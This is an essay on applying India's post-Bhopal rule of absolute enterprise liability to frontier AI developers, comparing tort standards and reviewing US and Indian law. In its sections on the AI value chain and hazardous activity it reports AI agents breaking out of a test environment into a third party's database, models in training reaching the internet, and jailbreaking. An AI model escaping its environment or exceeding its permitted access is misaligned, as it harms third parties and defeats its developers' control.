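# Absolute enterprise liability for frontier AI developers

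## The liability rules and the makers of frontier AI

Absolute enterprise liability is a rule of civil law under which a business that runs a hazardous activity must pay for the harm the activity causes, even if it was careful, and cannot use the usual defences. India's Supreme Court created the rule in 1986, after the Bhopal gas disaster. Some legal scholars and legislators now want something close to it for frontier AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

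The rule belongs to tort law, the part of civil law that lets an injured person sue whoever caused the injury for compensation. Tort law applies to new technologies without a new statute. As van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), a company already owes a duty of reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, even without a contract. In the United States, judges have made most of this law state by state, and legislatures can change it.

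### What an injured person has to prove

To succeed in an ordinary tort claim, the claimant must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that the defendant breached it by falling short of reasonable care, that the breach caused her injury, and that she suffered damage of a kind for which courts award money. The breach must be both a but-for cause, meaning that the harm would not have happened without it, and a proximate cause, meaning that the harm is not too remote from it. Bodily injury and broken property easily qualify as damage, but emotional distress and purely financial loss qualify only in narrow circumstances.

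The plaintiff must prove all four elements, and she loses the case if she fails to prove any one of them. The liability rules differ mainly in how much of that burden they remove, and a single accident is enough to compare them.

Suppose a chemical plant hires a contractor to service a storage tank. The contractor reinstalls a sound valve backwards, gas escapes, and a woman who lives across the road suffers lung damage. She sues the plant's owner, who had checked the contractor's record and followed every industry standard.

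Under **negligence**, a defendant is liable only for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The neighbour must show that the owner should have done something differently, and she probably can't. Courts treat a breach of industry safety standards as strong evidence of carelessness, but this owner followed them. She could sue the contractor, who was careless but may have no money. Courts in some places make the owner answer for a contractor's carelessness when the work is especially dangerous, but even there she has to prove that somebody was careless. Arguing that nobody should keep so much gas beside a row of houses won't help her much either. The law professor Gabriel Weil illustrates this in *Your AI Breaks It?* with a driver who runs someone over in a large SUV. The court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or the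 driver needed so big a car. Those last two questions concern what economists call activity level, which is how much of a risky activity someone does, as distinct from how carefully they do it.

**Product liability** is the liability of makers and sellers for harm caused by a defective product. In its stricter forms, the claimant must show that the product was defective and that the defect hurt her, but not how the defect arose. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe the doctrine as a mixture, with some standards close to negligence and a good deal of variation between states, which is more accurate than calling all of it strict, as lawyers often do. If the valve had been faulty, the neighbour would have a claim against its manufacturer. But the valve was not faulty, and the owner never put the escaping gas on the market, so she loses again. Product liability is somewhat hard to place on the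 scale because the claimant has to prove less than she would in negligence, but fewer accidents are covered.

Under **strict liability**, the neighbour wins if she proves that the gas came from the owner's tank and injured her. Neither the owner's carefulness nor the contractor's mistake is a defence. American courts apply a rule of this kind to activities they class as abnormally dangerous, and Weil's examples are blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. Much of the doctrine descends from the English case *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which a blameless mill owner had to pay for flooding a neighbouring mine because the contractors he hired had built his reservoir badly.

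The owner still has some defences. English courts excuse an owner when the harm came from a stranger's act that the owner could not have foreseen, or from a natural event too extraordinary to guard against. They also excuse an owner when the claimant consented to the danger or brought the harm on herself, or when a statute authorised the activity. If the valve had been correctly fitted but a stranger had climbed the fence at night and opened it, the neighbour might well recover nothing.

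Under **absolute liability**, the Indian rule for hazardous enterprises, the plant cannot use these defences, so she wins in both versions of the accident. She still has to prove that the plant's activity was hazardous, that it caused her injury and that she suffered damage, but she doesn't have to address anyone's conduct.

### Why the business should pay

Enterprise liability is the principle that a business should bear the accident costs of the activity it runs and profits from, rather than a fifth rule alongside these four. Many parts of the law reflect it. An employer pays for the torts its employees commit in the course of their work, and workers' compensation schemes pay for injuries on the job regardless of fault. Absolute liability takes the principle about as far as it can go.

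Its defenders have traditionally given three grounds. The first is fairness. The plant's owner chose the risk and takes the profit, while the neighbour did neither, so it seems wrong to leave her with the loss merely because nobody was careless. The second is the spreading of losses. Lung damage may ruin one household, but a company can insure against it or add a fraction of a cent to its prices. The third is prevention. The company knows its own plant and can make it safer, store less gas or store it elsewhere, and it will consider all of these if it has to pay for every accident.

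Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court famously argued for such liability in 1944, in a concurring opinion about a Coca-Cola bottle that had exploded in a waitress's hand. He argued that it would spread losses and help prevent injuries, and that an injured person can hardly identify the cause of a defect because she does not know the manufacturing process as the manufacturer does. This last argument is, if anything, stronger for AI models, whose inner workings are largely opaque even to the people who build them.

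The three grounds do not carry equal weight in the debate about frontier AI. The most detailed defence of negligence in that debate is *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, by the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, who mostly leaves fairness aside. He regards both legal doctrine and ordinary moral thinking as deeply divided over when fairness favours liability without fault. He also thinks it plausible that, where an activity carries a risk as large as a biological catastrophe, preventing harm and providing benefits matter far more than justice between two litigants. Weil also argues chiefly from prevention, but favours strict liability. He holds that a developer who pays for all the harm will slow down only when the expected harm begins to rival the benefits, which is when society would want it to. Ramakrishnan's concern is externalised benefits, the gains to society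 for which the developer is not paid. A company that bears all the costs of its model but collects only part of the benefits may hold back things that are worth having. Which of them is right depends partly on how large those unpaid benefits are, which neither establishes.

### From the training run to the user

A chemical plant has one owner and an enclosed site, whereas an AI model usually passes from the laboratory through several firms and people before it causes an injury. Together they are called the value chain, and their degree of control over the model varies along it.

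Developing a frontier model begins with training. A model is a very large mathematical function, and its parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine its output for each input. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer gathers an enormous body of text, mostly from the internet, and rents or builds the computing power, often in partnership with a cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft. The weights start out more or less random. A learning algorithm repeatedly feeds the model a piece of text, compares its prediction of the next fragment with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly. Further training makes this predictor useful. Human or AI annotators supply examples of good answers, and trial-and-error methods reward the model for responses that people prefer or for solutions that a computer can check. The developer chooses the data, the design and the rewards, but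 it does not write the model's behaviour line by line, as a programmer writes ordinary software, and it may not know everything the model can do when training ends.

Developers use many of their newest models internally before any customer sees them, above all to speed up AI research. The developer then controls the model, the computers and the task, but accidents can still happen. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues imagined a model writing a computer worm during testing, and the worm escaping and damaging machines around the world. In July 2026 OpenAI agents undergoing a test broke out of their test environment and into a database belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had sold the victim anything. Ramakrishnan notes that product liability hardly applies to harm of this sort, whereas negligence applies to it as it does to any risky conduct.

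The developer then chooses how to release the model. In a closed release, the most common choice at the frontier, outsiders use the model through a website or through a programming interface (API) that connects it to their own software. The weights stay on computers the developer controls. The developer can watch for suspicious requests, ask users to verify their identity, correct faults it discovers later, and cut off users' access. These measures are imperfect, since users find prompts that get around a model's safeguards, a practice known as jailbreaking.

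An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters the developer publishes, so that anyone can run or alter it. Publication cannot be undone. Anyone with modest technical skill can remove the safeguards by training the model a little further, and the developer can neither see this nor stop it. But publication also lets outside researchers examine the weights directly, which much safety research requires, and it makes power less concentrated in a few companies. Some developers take a middle course and give selected groups access first. Anthropic did this in 2026 with a model that was unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, so that the people responsible for critical infrastructure could use it before the wider public. Developers can also lose control of weights they did not intend to release, if a thief or a disloyal employee takes them.

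Other firms often adapt the model before it reaches the public. A fine-tuner trains it further on a narrower set of examples, such as legal questions and answers. Fine-tuning a closed model happens through the developer's API, so the developer can withdraw access if it notices something wrong, but an open-weight model can be fine-tuned anywhere. An integrator builds the model into a product, writes the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, and connects the model to tools such as a web browser, a payment system or a company's files. These decisions can turn a program that only produces text into an agent that acts. The deployer, which may also be the integrator, is the person or firm that uses the model in its own product or operations. It decides what the agent may do and who supervises it. Finally, the user types a request.

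Both versions of the chemical leak have counterparts in AI. A fine-tuner who weakens a safeguard by mistake resembles the clumsy contractor, although the developer may never have hired or even met the fine-tuner. A criminal who jailbreaks a model resembles the man who climbed the fence. In practice, the liability rules differ largely over whether the developer should still pay in such cases. That question is harder for AI than for the chemical plant because so many people come between the developer and the victim, and some of them have more control than the developer does.

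### Lawsuits in place of new rules

Ramakrishnan finds that negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States today. Courts have not settled whether a model counts as a product. The reach of existing law became a political question in autumn 2026, when senior officials in the Trump administration began to present that law as the main safeguard against dangerous AI.

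Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC in September that the government would not give the laboratories a "liability shield". *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that he also called the Hugging Face break-in the responsibility of OpenAI's management. He told Congress that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, shared Bessent's view that existing liability law would work better than new rules. On October 9 the administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned companies that they must disclose incidents involving their models and remedy "any and all harm".

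This was a change of emphasis from March, when the administration issued the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In it, the administration asked Congress to create no new federal body to write AI rules and to leave the states' general laws in force, which is broadly consistent with relying on lawsuits. But it also asked Congress to stop states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. If "penalise" includes awards of damages, that would protect the developer in exactly the case of the man who climbed the fence. The task force has since urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from the software vendor Emergent. Regulatory liability means government penalties, so limiting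 it need not affect a victim's own claim.

Lawyers doubt that existing law is adequate. The main federal hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acts by itself. In *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Stanciuc (2026) quotes Weil's warning that agents could do what would be a crime for a human "and yet no one could be liable under current law". It is also unclear how a court would divide responsibility between the company that built a model and the business that deployed it.

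Members of Congress from both parties have responded with bills. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable for hacking by their models if they fail to set reasonable limits on it, so liability would still depend on the developer's conduct. Representative Lori Trahan's draft, which Wu (2026) reported on October 7 in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, would hold developers responsible even when they had taken reasonable care. More bills may follow. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterm elections and are preparing legislation on company liability, among other AI measures, according to a Reuters report carried by EconoTimes in *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). The debate in Congress is thus about whether a careful developer should pay. Absolute liability would go further and make the developer pay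 even when a stranger's act caused the harm.

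## How India created absolute liability after Bhopal, and what it delivered

India's Supreme Court took that further step in December 1986, when it created absolute liability in *M.C. Mehta and Anr. vs. Union of India & Ors* (1986). The case arose from a gas leak at a chemical works in Delhi, though many people mistake it for the Bhopal case. The victims of Bhopal got their money from a settlement in 1989, and no trial ever established whether Union Carbide was liable to them.

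### Bhopal and the English rule

On the night of December 2, 1984, methyl isocyanate, a very poisonous chemical used to make pesticides, escaped from storage tanks at a factory in Bhopal, the capital of Madhya Pradesh. The wind carried it into the huts beside the plant. The Indian government first counted 2,660 deaths and eventually 5,295, and tens of thousands more suffered serious injuries. The factory belonged to Union Carbide India Limited. Union Carbide Corporation of New York owned just under 51 per cent of that company. The Supreme Court of India noted in a related case that two state-run institutions, the Life Insurance Corporation and the Unit Trust of India, together held another 22 per cent.

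The usual starting point for an escape of this kind was *Rylands v Fletcher*, which the House of Lords decided in 1868. The mill owners had to pay for the damage from their reservoir, although they hadn't known about the disused mine shafts under their land that gave way as it filled. Justice Blackburn had stated the rule in the court below that a person who brings onto his land, for his own purposes, something likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". In the House of Lords, Lord Cranworth added that the question was whether the defendant's acts had caused the damage, not whether he had taken due care.

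The rule had limits from the beginning. Blackburn allowed only two of the defences, the claimant's own fault and an act of God (an extraordinary natural event). Lord Cairns, the Lord Chancellor, confined the rule to "non-natural" uses of land, so an owner who used his land in the ordinary way was not liable if water gathered there and ran naturally into a neighbour's mine. Later English courts added the other defences, including the act of a stranger.

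The exception for strangers could have mattered in Bhopal. In *Union Carbide Corporation v. Union of India*, Venkatachalliah (1991), one of the judges who later reviewed the settlement, noted that Union Carbide had at one point raised the possibility of sabotage. If a court had accepted that account and treated the saboteur as a stranger, the victims might have lost under *Rylands*.

### The leak in Delhi

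In 1985 the lawyer M.C. Mehta petitioned the Supreme Court to close several units of Shriram Foods and Fertiliser Industries, which made chlorine and caustic soda in a crowded part of Delhi. While the petition was pending, oleum, a fuming form of sulphuric acid, escaped from one of the units on December 4 and 6, almost exactly a year after Bhopal. One person died. The Delhi Legal Aid and Advice Board and the Delhi Bar Association then asked the court to compensate the people exposed to the gas.

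In February 1986, three judges of the Supreme Court of India let the plant reopen on safety conditions and made the company deposit 2 million rupees as security for the victims' claims (*M.C. Mehta and Anr. v. Union of India (UOI) and Ors*, 1986). They sent the question of compensation to a bench of five judges, which finished hearing argument on December 15, 1986 and gave judgment within the week.

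The defendant in *Mehta* was Shriram, and Union Carbide settled without any finding of liability. The Bhopal and Shriram leaks came so close together that later accounts often merge them. *Bhopal Gas Tragedy to the Vizag Gas Leak* (Belal, 2020) moves from the Bhopal leak to the *Mehta* judgment as though the court had been ruling on Union Carbide. *The Bhopal Gas Leak Case* (Manderna and Vatsa) goes further and wrongly states that the Supreme Court held Union Carbide absolutely liable in 1989.

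### What the court laid down

The rule in *Mehta* applies to an enterprise in a "hazardous or inherently dangerous" industry that poses a potential threat to people who work in the factory or live around it. The Supreme Court did not define "hazardous", but a chlorine plant surrounded by housing clearly qualified. The Court dropped the requirements in *Rylands* that the use of the land be unusual and that something escape from it. The judges mentioned escaping gas only as an example of an accident, so a worker poisoned inside the factory can claim as well as a neighbour.

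Such an enterprise owes the community an absolute duty to ensure that its activity harms nobody. The duty is also non-delegable, so the enterprise remains responsible for the result even if it gives the work to a contractor.

The enterprise cannot escape liability by proving that it took all reasonable care or by relying on the exceptions to *Rylands*. The rule probably covers sabotage too, because the exceptions the judges rejected included the act of a stranger. Some doubt remains because they stated the rule for harm from an accident in the operation of the activity, and a deliberate attack is not an accident in the ordinary sense. The outcome of the Delhi case did not depend on this question.

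The last part of the rule concerns the amount of compensation. Tort compensation normally restores what the victim has lost, so it is the same whoever pays it. Chief Justice P.N. Bhagwati, who wrote the judgment, held that in these cases it must rise with the "magnitude and capacity" of the enterprise in order to deter, but he gave no formula. Scaling compensation this way is also hard to reconcile with his argument that an enterprise should absorb the cost of its accidents as an overhead. That argument implies that the payment should depend on the harm, but under the rule a large company would pay more than a small one for an identical leak.

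Bhagwati's other reasons are closer to the traditional grounds for enterprise liability. A person poisoned by a factory cannot work out which substance or process went wrong. The enterprise alone has the resources to discover dangers, guard against them and warn people. If the law permits a business to run a dangerous activity for profit, it should presume that the permission is conditional on the business paying for accidents. He also thought that a rule from the 1860s could not guide an economy with modern industry, and that India no longer needed "the crutches of a foreign legal order".

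Not all of these reasons support removing every exception. A company knows its own valves and tanks far better than its neighbours do, but it may be no better than they are at predicting an earthquake or a determined intruder. The argument about conditional permission does cover those cases, because a business that accepts the profits of a dangerous activity on condition that it pays for accidents has also agreed to pay for those caused by earthquakes and intruders.

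The victims of the oleum leak nevertheless left court without an award, because of the court they had chosen rather than the liability standard. They had gone straight to the Supreme Court under Article 32 of the constitution, which lets people enforce their fundamental rights there, and relied on the right to life. The judges held that they could order compensation under that article when a violation was gross and obvious. But fundamental rights mainly bind the state, and the judges said they had not had time to decide whether a private company like Shriram could fall under the same duties. So they announced the liability rule without applying it, and told the Delhi Legal Aid and Advice Board to sue Shriram in the ordinary courts within two months, at the Delhi administration's expense, before judges whom the High Court would nominate.

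### What the victims of Bhopal received

A 1985 statute gave the Indian government the exclusive right to represent the Bhopal victims. The government sued Union Carbide Corporation in New York, where many victims had already sued. Judge Keenan dismissed the cases in 1986, largely because the witnesses and evidence were in India. The government then sued in Bhopal for $3.3 billion. In December 1987 the district judge ordered Union Carbide to pay 3.5 billion rupees while the case continued. The High Court of Madhya Pradesh cut this to 2.5 billion rupees in April 1988, and both sides appealed to the Supreme Court.

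The Supreme Court of India urged the two sides to settle, and later gave its reasons in *Union Carbide Corporation v Union of India* (1989). Union Carbide stood by an earlier offer of $350 million, or $426 million with interest, while the Attorney General would not accept less than $500 million. Both left the figure to the court. On February 14, 1989, the court set it at $470 million, about a seventh of the original claim, and ended all civil and criminal proceedings. The parent company was to pay $425 million and the Indian subsidiary $45 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India's bitter four-year fight with Union Carbide* (1989).

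To check that $470 million was reasonable, the judges made what they called a rough and ready estimate. They allowed for about 3,000 deaths, some 50,000 serious injuries and 150,000 smaller claims, such as those for minor injuries and lost livestock. That works out to roughly $2,300 per claim. But by October 2022 the official number of victims had grown to 573,485, according to Chemistry World's *Indian supreme court ruling effectively ends Bhopal compensation claims from Dow*. Divided among that many people, the same sum comes to about $820 each.

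The victims received more in rupees than this figure suggests, because the fund earned interest and the dollar rose. The authorities eventually distributed more than 30 billion rupees, four times the 7.5 billion the settlement was worth in 1989. Recognised victims received an average of about 53,000 rupees each, in two rounds of payments years apart. Injured people received between 50,000 and 400,000 rupees, according to the government's evidence.

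*Mehta* had some influence on the case, although no court ever gave a final ruling on liability. When the High Court set the interim payment in April 1988, it relied on the rule of absolute liability to find that the government had more than a prima facie case against Union Carbide. It also assumed that the family of each person killed would win 200,000 rupees at trial, and justified the figure by the principle that compensation should reflect the size of the enterprise. An ordinary award for an adult with a similar income would have been 80,000 to 100,000 rupees. The Supreme Court then used the High Court's figures in its own estimate.

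Critics accused the judges of throwing away a chance to rule on the liability of multinational companies. The judges answered that thousands of destitute people could not wait for the law to be settled. They also mentioned a hint from Union Carbide's lawyers that the court had changed the law in *Mehta* with only their client in mind. The complaint has some force, since the court decided *Mehta* two years after the leak, while the government's suit was pending. The judges thought it overlooked the new rule's purpose, which was to set social limits on dangerous business. Because of the settlement, they did not have to decide whether the rule applied to Bhopal.

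### Reaching the parent company

The location of Union Carbide's assets strongly influenced the size of the settlement. Its assets in India, held through its subsidiary, were worth about 1 billion rupees, or $63 million at the settlement's exchange rate. Anything more had to come from the parent company in the United States. A parent is not ordinarily liable for its subsidiary's debts, because the law treats the two as separate persons, and Bhagwati had not said whether "enterprise" included a majority shareholder. The government had sued the parent directly, but the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the parent was liable.

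Even if the Indian government had won completely in Bhopal, it would still have had to enforce the judgment in America. Judge Keenan had tried to deal with this when he sent the case to India, by requiring Union Carbide to accept the jurisdiction of the Indian courts and to pay whatever they finally awarded, provided that they observed minimal due process. In 1987 a federal appeals court upheld the jurisdiction condition but found the payment condition unnecessary, because New York law already made final foreign money judgments enforceable. It added that Union Carbide could resist enforcement if the Indian courts had denied it due process.

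Chief Justice Ranganath Misra saw a danger in that remark. In *Union Carbide Corporation Etc. Etc v. Union Of India Etc. Etc* (1991), the Supreme Court of India's review of the settlement, he argued that a judgment based on the *Mehta* rule would have had a different foundation from American law, so it would be "open to attack" and "may not be executable". If he was right, the stricter rule would have made the victims less likely to collect anything beyond the subsidiary's assets.

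Misra may have overstated the danger. The objections that the American court had listed were mostly about procedure: biased tribunals, lack of jurisdiction, insufficient notice and fraud. They did not include the absence of a defence that American law would have allowed. Union Carbide might have had a stronger objection in the fact that the rule was newer than the accident. No court tested either argument, and the delay Misra expected was reason enough to settle. He thought the trial would last eight to ten years and the appeals another ten, with enforcement in America still to follow.

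The obstacles at Bhopal were jurisdiction, assets and time. A person in India suing an American AI developer under absolute liability today could face all three, especially if the developer kept few assets in the country.

### The shortfall

In its 1991 review, the court upheld the settlement but revived the criminal proceedings. The majority also held that the Indian government must cover any shortfall in the settlement fund, which shifted part of the risk from Union Carbide to taxpayers. Justice Ahmadi dissented on this point. The court also told the government to buy eight years of medical insurance for at least 100,000 people, to cover those who had breathed the gas and might fall ill later, as well as children not yet born.

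The government never bought it, as the Supreme Court of India's *Union of India & Ors. versus M/S. Union Carbide Corporation & Ors* (2023) showed. In that case, the government sought more money from the company through a petition filed in 2010, on the grounds that the victims had been undercounted. There had been 5,295 deaths instead of 3,000, 35,455 temporary disabilities instead of 20,000, and 527,894 minor injuries instead of 50,000. The government originally sought over $1 billion, and The Open University's *Bhopal 2023* reports that the state of Madhya Pradesh and other groups argued for $8.1 billion.

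Five judges refused to reopen the settlement. They held that a court can only uphold a settlement or set it aside, and can set it aside only for fraud, which the government had not alleged. They called the government's failure to buy insurance gross negligence and saw no reason to make Union Carbide pay for it. They also pointed out that the government had opposed the victims' own attempts to reopen the settlement, and that 500 million rupees of the fund were still unspent. Setting the settlement aside would have been risky in any case. Union Carbide's lawyers argued that the old suit would then revive, that the government would have to prove liability from the beginning, and that the company could claim back its $470 million with interest. Dow's *Government of India Curative Petition* maintains that the Indian court had no jurisdiction over Dow, which acquired Union Carbide in 2001.

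DW's *India* (2023) reported on the day of the ruling that thousands of survivors say they, their children and their grandchildren are still ill because of toxic waste from the site. Absolute liability would not necessarily have helped them. The judges observed that the common law compensates such victims only with a lump sum, and a court awarding one after a trial must also guess at illnesses that have not yet appeared.

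### Whether *Mehta* is binding law

For some years it was unclear whether the rule had any legal force. A court's statement of law binds later courts only if the decision depended on it, and lawyers call any other statement *obiter*. Misra, who had been one of the five judges in *Mehta*, wrote in 1991 that it was "essentially obiter" because the court had awarded nothing. The other judges in the 1991 majority expressed no view.

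The Supreme Court of India rejected his opinion in February 1996, in a case about chemical companies that had poisoned the soil and wells of Bichhri, a village in Rajasthan. The judges reasoned that the *Mehta* rule had been necessary to the decision in that case, because the court had told the victims to sue on the basis of it. The companies' lawyer urged them to prefer *Rylands*, but English and Australian courts had recently been narrowing that rule. In December 1993 the House of Lords had excused a tannery whose solvent contaminated a water company's well, because the tannery could not have foreseen that kind of damage. In 1994 the High Court of Australia had absorbed *Rylands* into negligence altogether. The Indian judges wanted a simpler rule, and held that a person who carries on a hazardous activity must make good the loss it causes, without the victim having to show that anyone could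 have foreseen it.

They then held the companies absolutely liable for the harm to the villagers and for cleaning up about 350 hectares. Government experts had estimated that the cleanup would cost more than 400 million rupees. The rule was actually applied here, but the case was an easy one because the companies had operated unlawfully and disobeyed court orders, so the villagers could very likely have won by proving negligence. As in Delhi, villagers who wanted damages for their own losses had to bring separate suits.

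Parliament also passed laws that removed the need to prove fault. Under the Public Liability Insurance Act 1991, a business that handles hazardous substances must carry insurance, and accident victims receive fixed payments without showing that anyone was careless. These payments were originally small, at 25,000 rupees for a death plus up to 12,500 for medical costs, but victims could still sue for more. The National Green Tribunal Act 2010 created a specialist environmental court that can order compensation and must apply "the principle of no fault" after an accident. The Act does not mention the exceptions to *Rylands*, so the tribunal's standard could be read as either strict or absolute.

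That argument arose in 2020, after styrene vapour escaped in May from the LG Polymers plant at Visakhapatnam, on the east coast, and killed at least eleven people. The tribunal ordered the company to pay 500 million rupees and described its liability as strict. Belal called this a step backwards, because a company under strict liability can still look for an exception, and suggested that the tribunal may have been influenced by the lower death toll, the smaller population and a heavier gas that stayed within 1.5 kilometres of the plant. None of these should matter under *Mehta*, where the rule depends on the danger of the activity and not on the toll of a particular accident. In a further order that June, the tribunal described the liability as both strict and absolute. The wording probably made little difference to LG Polymers, which had to pay under the first order anyway, but it would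 matter to a company that could blame an accident on a stranger or a cyclone.

### The nuclear exception

Parliament chose a different rule for nuclear power. The Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act 2010 required a plant's operator to compensate victims regardless of fault, as under *Mehta*. But according to PRS Legislative Research's *Summary SHANTI Bill 2025*, the Act capped the operator's liability at 15 billion rupees for a reactor of 10 megawatts or more, and the central government bore the excess. The operator also had a defence if a natural disaster caused the accident. ThePrint lists armed conflict and terrorism among the exceptions in the law that replaced the 2010 Act. Parliament kept *Mehta*'s rule that an operator is liable even if it was careful, but restored some of the old defences and limited the amount.

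The 2010 Act was stricter on suppliers than most nuclear laws. An operator that had paid the victims could recover the money from a supplier whose defective equipment had caused the accident, even if their contract said nothing about it. Foreign manufacturers considered this risk commercially unviable, according to *Back in Play*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, and an insurance pool set up in 2015 did not change their minds. So the threat of liability affected suppliers' behaviour by keeping them out of the market. Because they stayed away, it is hard to tell whether the threat also made anyone's equipment safer.

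The replacement, the SHANTI Act, received the president's assent on December 20, 2025, thirty-nine years after the *Mehta* judgment. Sharma (2026), in *Shanti Act Advances Reform, Streamlines and Dilutes Liability*, notes that it also ended the government's monopoly on nuclear generation. The Act caps an operator's liability at between 1 billion and 30 billion rupees, depending on the reactor's power. The highest cap is about what the victims of Bhopal have received in total, before adjusting for inflation. An operator can recover from a supplier only if their contract provides for it or the supplier intended the damage. This is close to full channelling, which directs all liability for an accident to one party.

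The government remains liable above the operator's limit, as Norton Rose Fulbright's *SHANTI Act* explains, and India can also draw on an international fund. But Energetica India's *India's SHANTI Act* puts the overall ceiling for each accident at 300 million special drawing rights (an International Monetary Fund unit) unless the government specifies another amount. This default is worth roughly $400 million, less than Union Carbide paid in 1989. Victims may also find it harder to sue outside the scheme. The 2010 Act left room for ordinary tort claims against operators, but the new one bars civil courts from matters that its own claims bodies can decide. The Wire's *Modi's SHANTI Bill Promises Peace for Nuclear Suppliers* criticises this change.

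Parliament's motive resembles Ramakrishnan's concern about frontier AI, that unlimited liability can hold back an activity whose benefits society wants. Opponents of the Act have challenged its liability limits in the Supreme Court, where their lawyer, Prashant Bhushan, said in August 2026 that the limits allowed operators to cut corners on safety. Chief Justice Surya Kant replied that Parliament wanted to attract investment, and that limiting the operator's liability did not stop a court from granting fair compensation, according to The Pioneer's *Nuclear liability cap* (2026). Roy's *Courts can override liability caps under SHANTI Act for nuclear accidents* presents this as settled, but the judges had only asked the government for its position. If they rule that courts can make operators pay more than the Act provides, private nuclear companies could again face the open-ended liability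 that Parliament meant to spare them.

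## Whether frontier AI development counts as a hazardous activity

A rule like *Mehta* applies only if the defendant's business is hazardous, a term the Indian judges did not define. Training AI models is much less obviously hazardous than running a chlorine plant in Delhi. American courts have a more detailed test for whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, or "ultrahazardous" in older and some current writing.

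### The two American tests

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, publishes summaries of American common law called Restatements. They bind no court, but judges often follow them. Under section 520 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, published in 1977, a judge considers six factors:

1. whether the activity creates a high degree of risk of some harm to other people, their land or their belongings;
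2. how likely it is that the resulting harm will be great;
3. whether the risk remains even with reasonable care;
4. how far the activity is from being a matter of common usage;
5. whether the activity is inappropriate to its location;
6. how far its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

An activity need not satisfy all six factors in section 520 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, and none has a fixed weight. Section 20 of the *Restatement (Third)*, published in 2010, is narrower and has two requirements. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when "all actors" take reasonable care, and it must not be one of common usage. Section 20 does not list the activity's location or its value to the community as factors.

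Read literally, the words "all actors" in section 20 may exclude the risk that someone misuses a model. Dynamite can injure a passer-by even when everyone involved is careful, but a model that helps a criminal write malicious software does harm only because of the criminal. If the criminal is one of the actors, only the risk from the model's own behaviour counts. Section 20 also covers only physical harm, meaning bodily injury and damage to property, so it may not cover data theft.

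### Training, internal use and release

"Frontier AI development" is really several activities, and the factors point in different directions for each.

Training looks like the safest stage, since the model has no users yet and the developer can keep it on isolated computers, but that isolation can fail. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models still in training reached the internet in May 2026, although the company had not given them access. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that the danger begins during development, because a system could escape control or be stolen before release. Internal use adds to the risk, since the developer gives the model tools and long tasks. After release, the main danger is misuse, because far more people can use the model than the developer could vet.

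The severity of a possible AI catastrophe is easier to argue about than its likelihood, because there is no record of such catastrophes comparable to the long accident record for blasting. A claimant may not need one under section 520, since its commentary accepts a slight probability if the possible harm is as great as that of a nuclear explosion. Weil points out that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement does not estimate the probability of extinction, but it would be awkward for the companies' lawyers in court.

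The common-usage factor favours the claimant before release, because very few companies train frontier models and only the developer uses an unreleased one. Ramakrishnan expects the factor to turn against the claimant for release as more developers, including foreign ones, learn to build models with dangerous capabilities. He cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who predicted in April 2026 that Chinese open-source models would match the hacking capabilities of Anthropic's newest model within a year and a half. That change would weaken a claim under section 520 and defeat one under section 20.

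The common-usage exception might cover frontier AI development even while only a few companies do it. The commentary to section 20 treats gas mains and electric wires as common usage even where one company runs them all, because they are everywhere in the community. A developer could make the same argument about a popular chatbot. But the usual justification for the exception is that people who impose similar risks on one another, as drivers do, have little reason to complain. This justification fits frontier AI poorly, because even if a hundred companies trained such models instead of five, nearly everyone at risk would still have no part in training them.

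Location is a hard factor to apply to frontier AI. Setting off explosives is more dangerous in a city than in a desert, but a data centre's location hardly matters when harm travels over networks. Release has no particular location. During training and internal use, the nearest equivalent is probably the computing environment, and a judge might consider a computer with a possible route to the internet an inappropriate place to test a model's hacking ability.

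The value of the activity to the community weighs mostly against classifying release as abnormally dangerous, because the public begins to benefit at release. Training is valuable only because it makes later uses of the model possible. The factor is mixed for internal use, which includes the tests developers run to learn which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during one of these tests.

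### The argument that care is not enough

The remaining factor, whether reasonable care can remove the danger, appears in both Restatements, and the case for counting frontier AI development as hazardous depends heavily on it. Weil argues that building powerful systems nobody fully understands is both uncommon and very risky, even for careful developers. Making AI systems behave as intended is an unsolved technical problem, so a company could adopt every known precaution and still release a model that helps someone shut down a city's power grid. In 2024 the developer Anthropic told California lawmakers that in AI safety "best practices are the subject of original scientific research". If researchers are still working out what the best practices are, a serious risk may remain even when a developer follows them.

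Ramakrishnan describes Renee Henson's 2024 article in the *Temple Law Review* as defending strict liability for catastrophic harms from AI models. Limiting the rule to catastrophes makes it easier to satisfy the factor about great harm, but leaves most everyday injuries to other rules.

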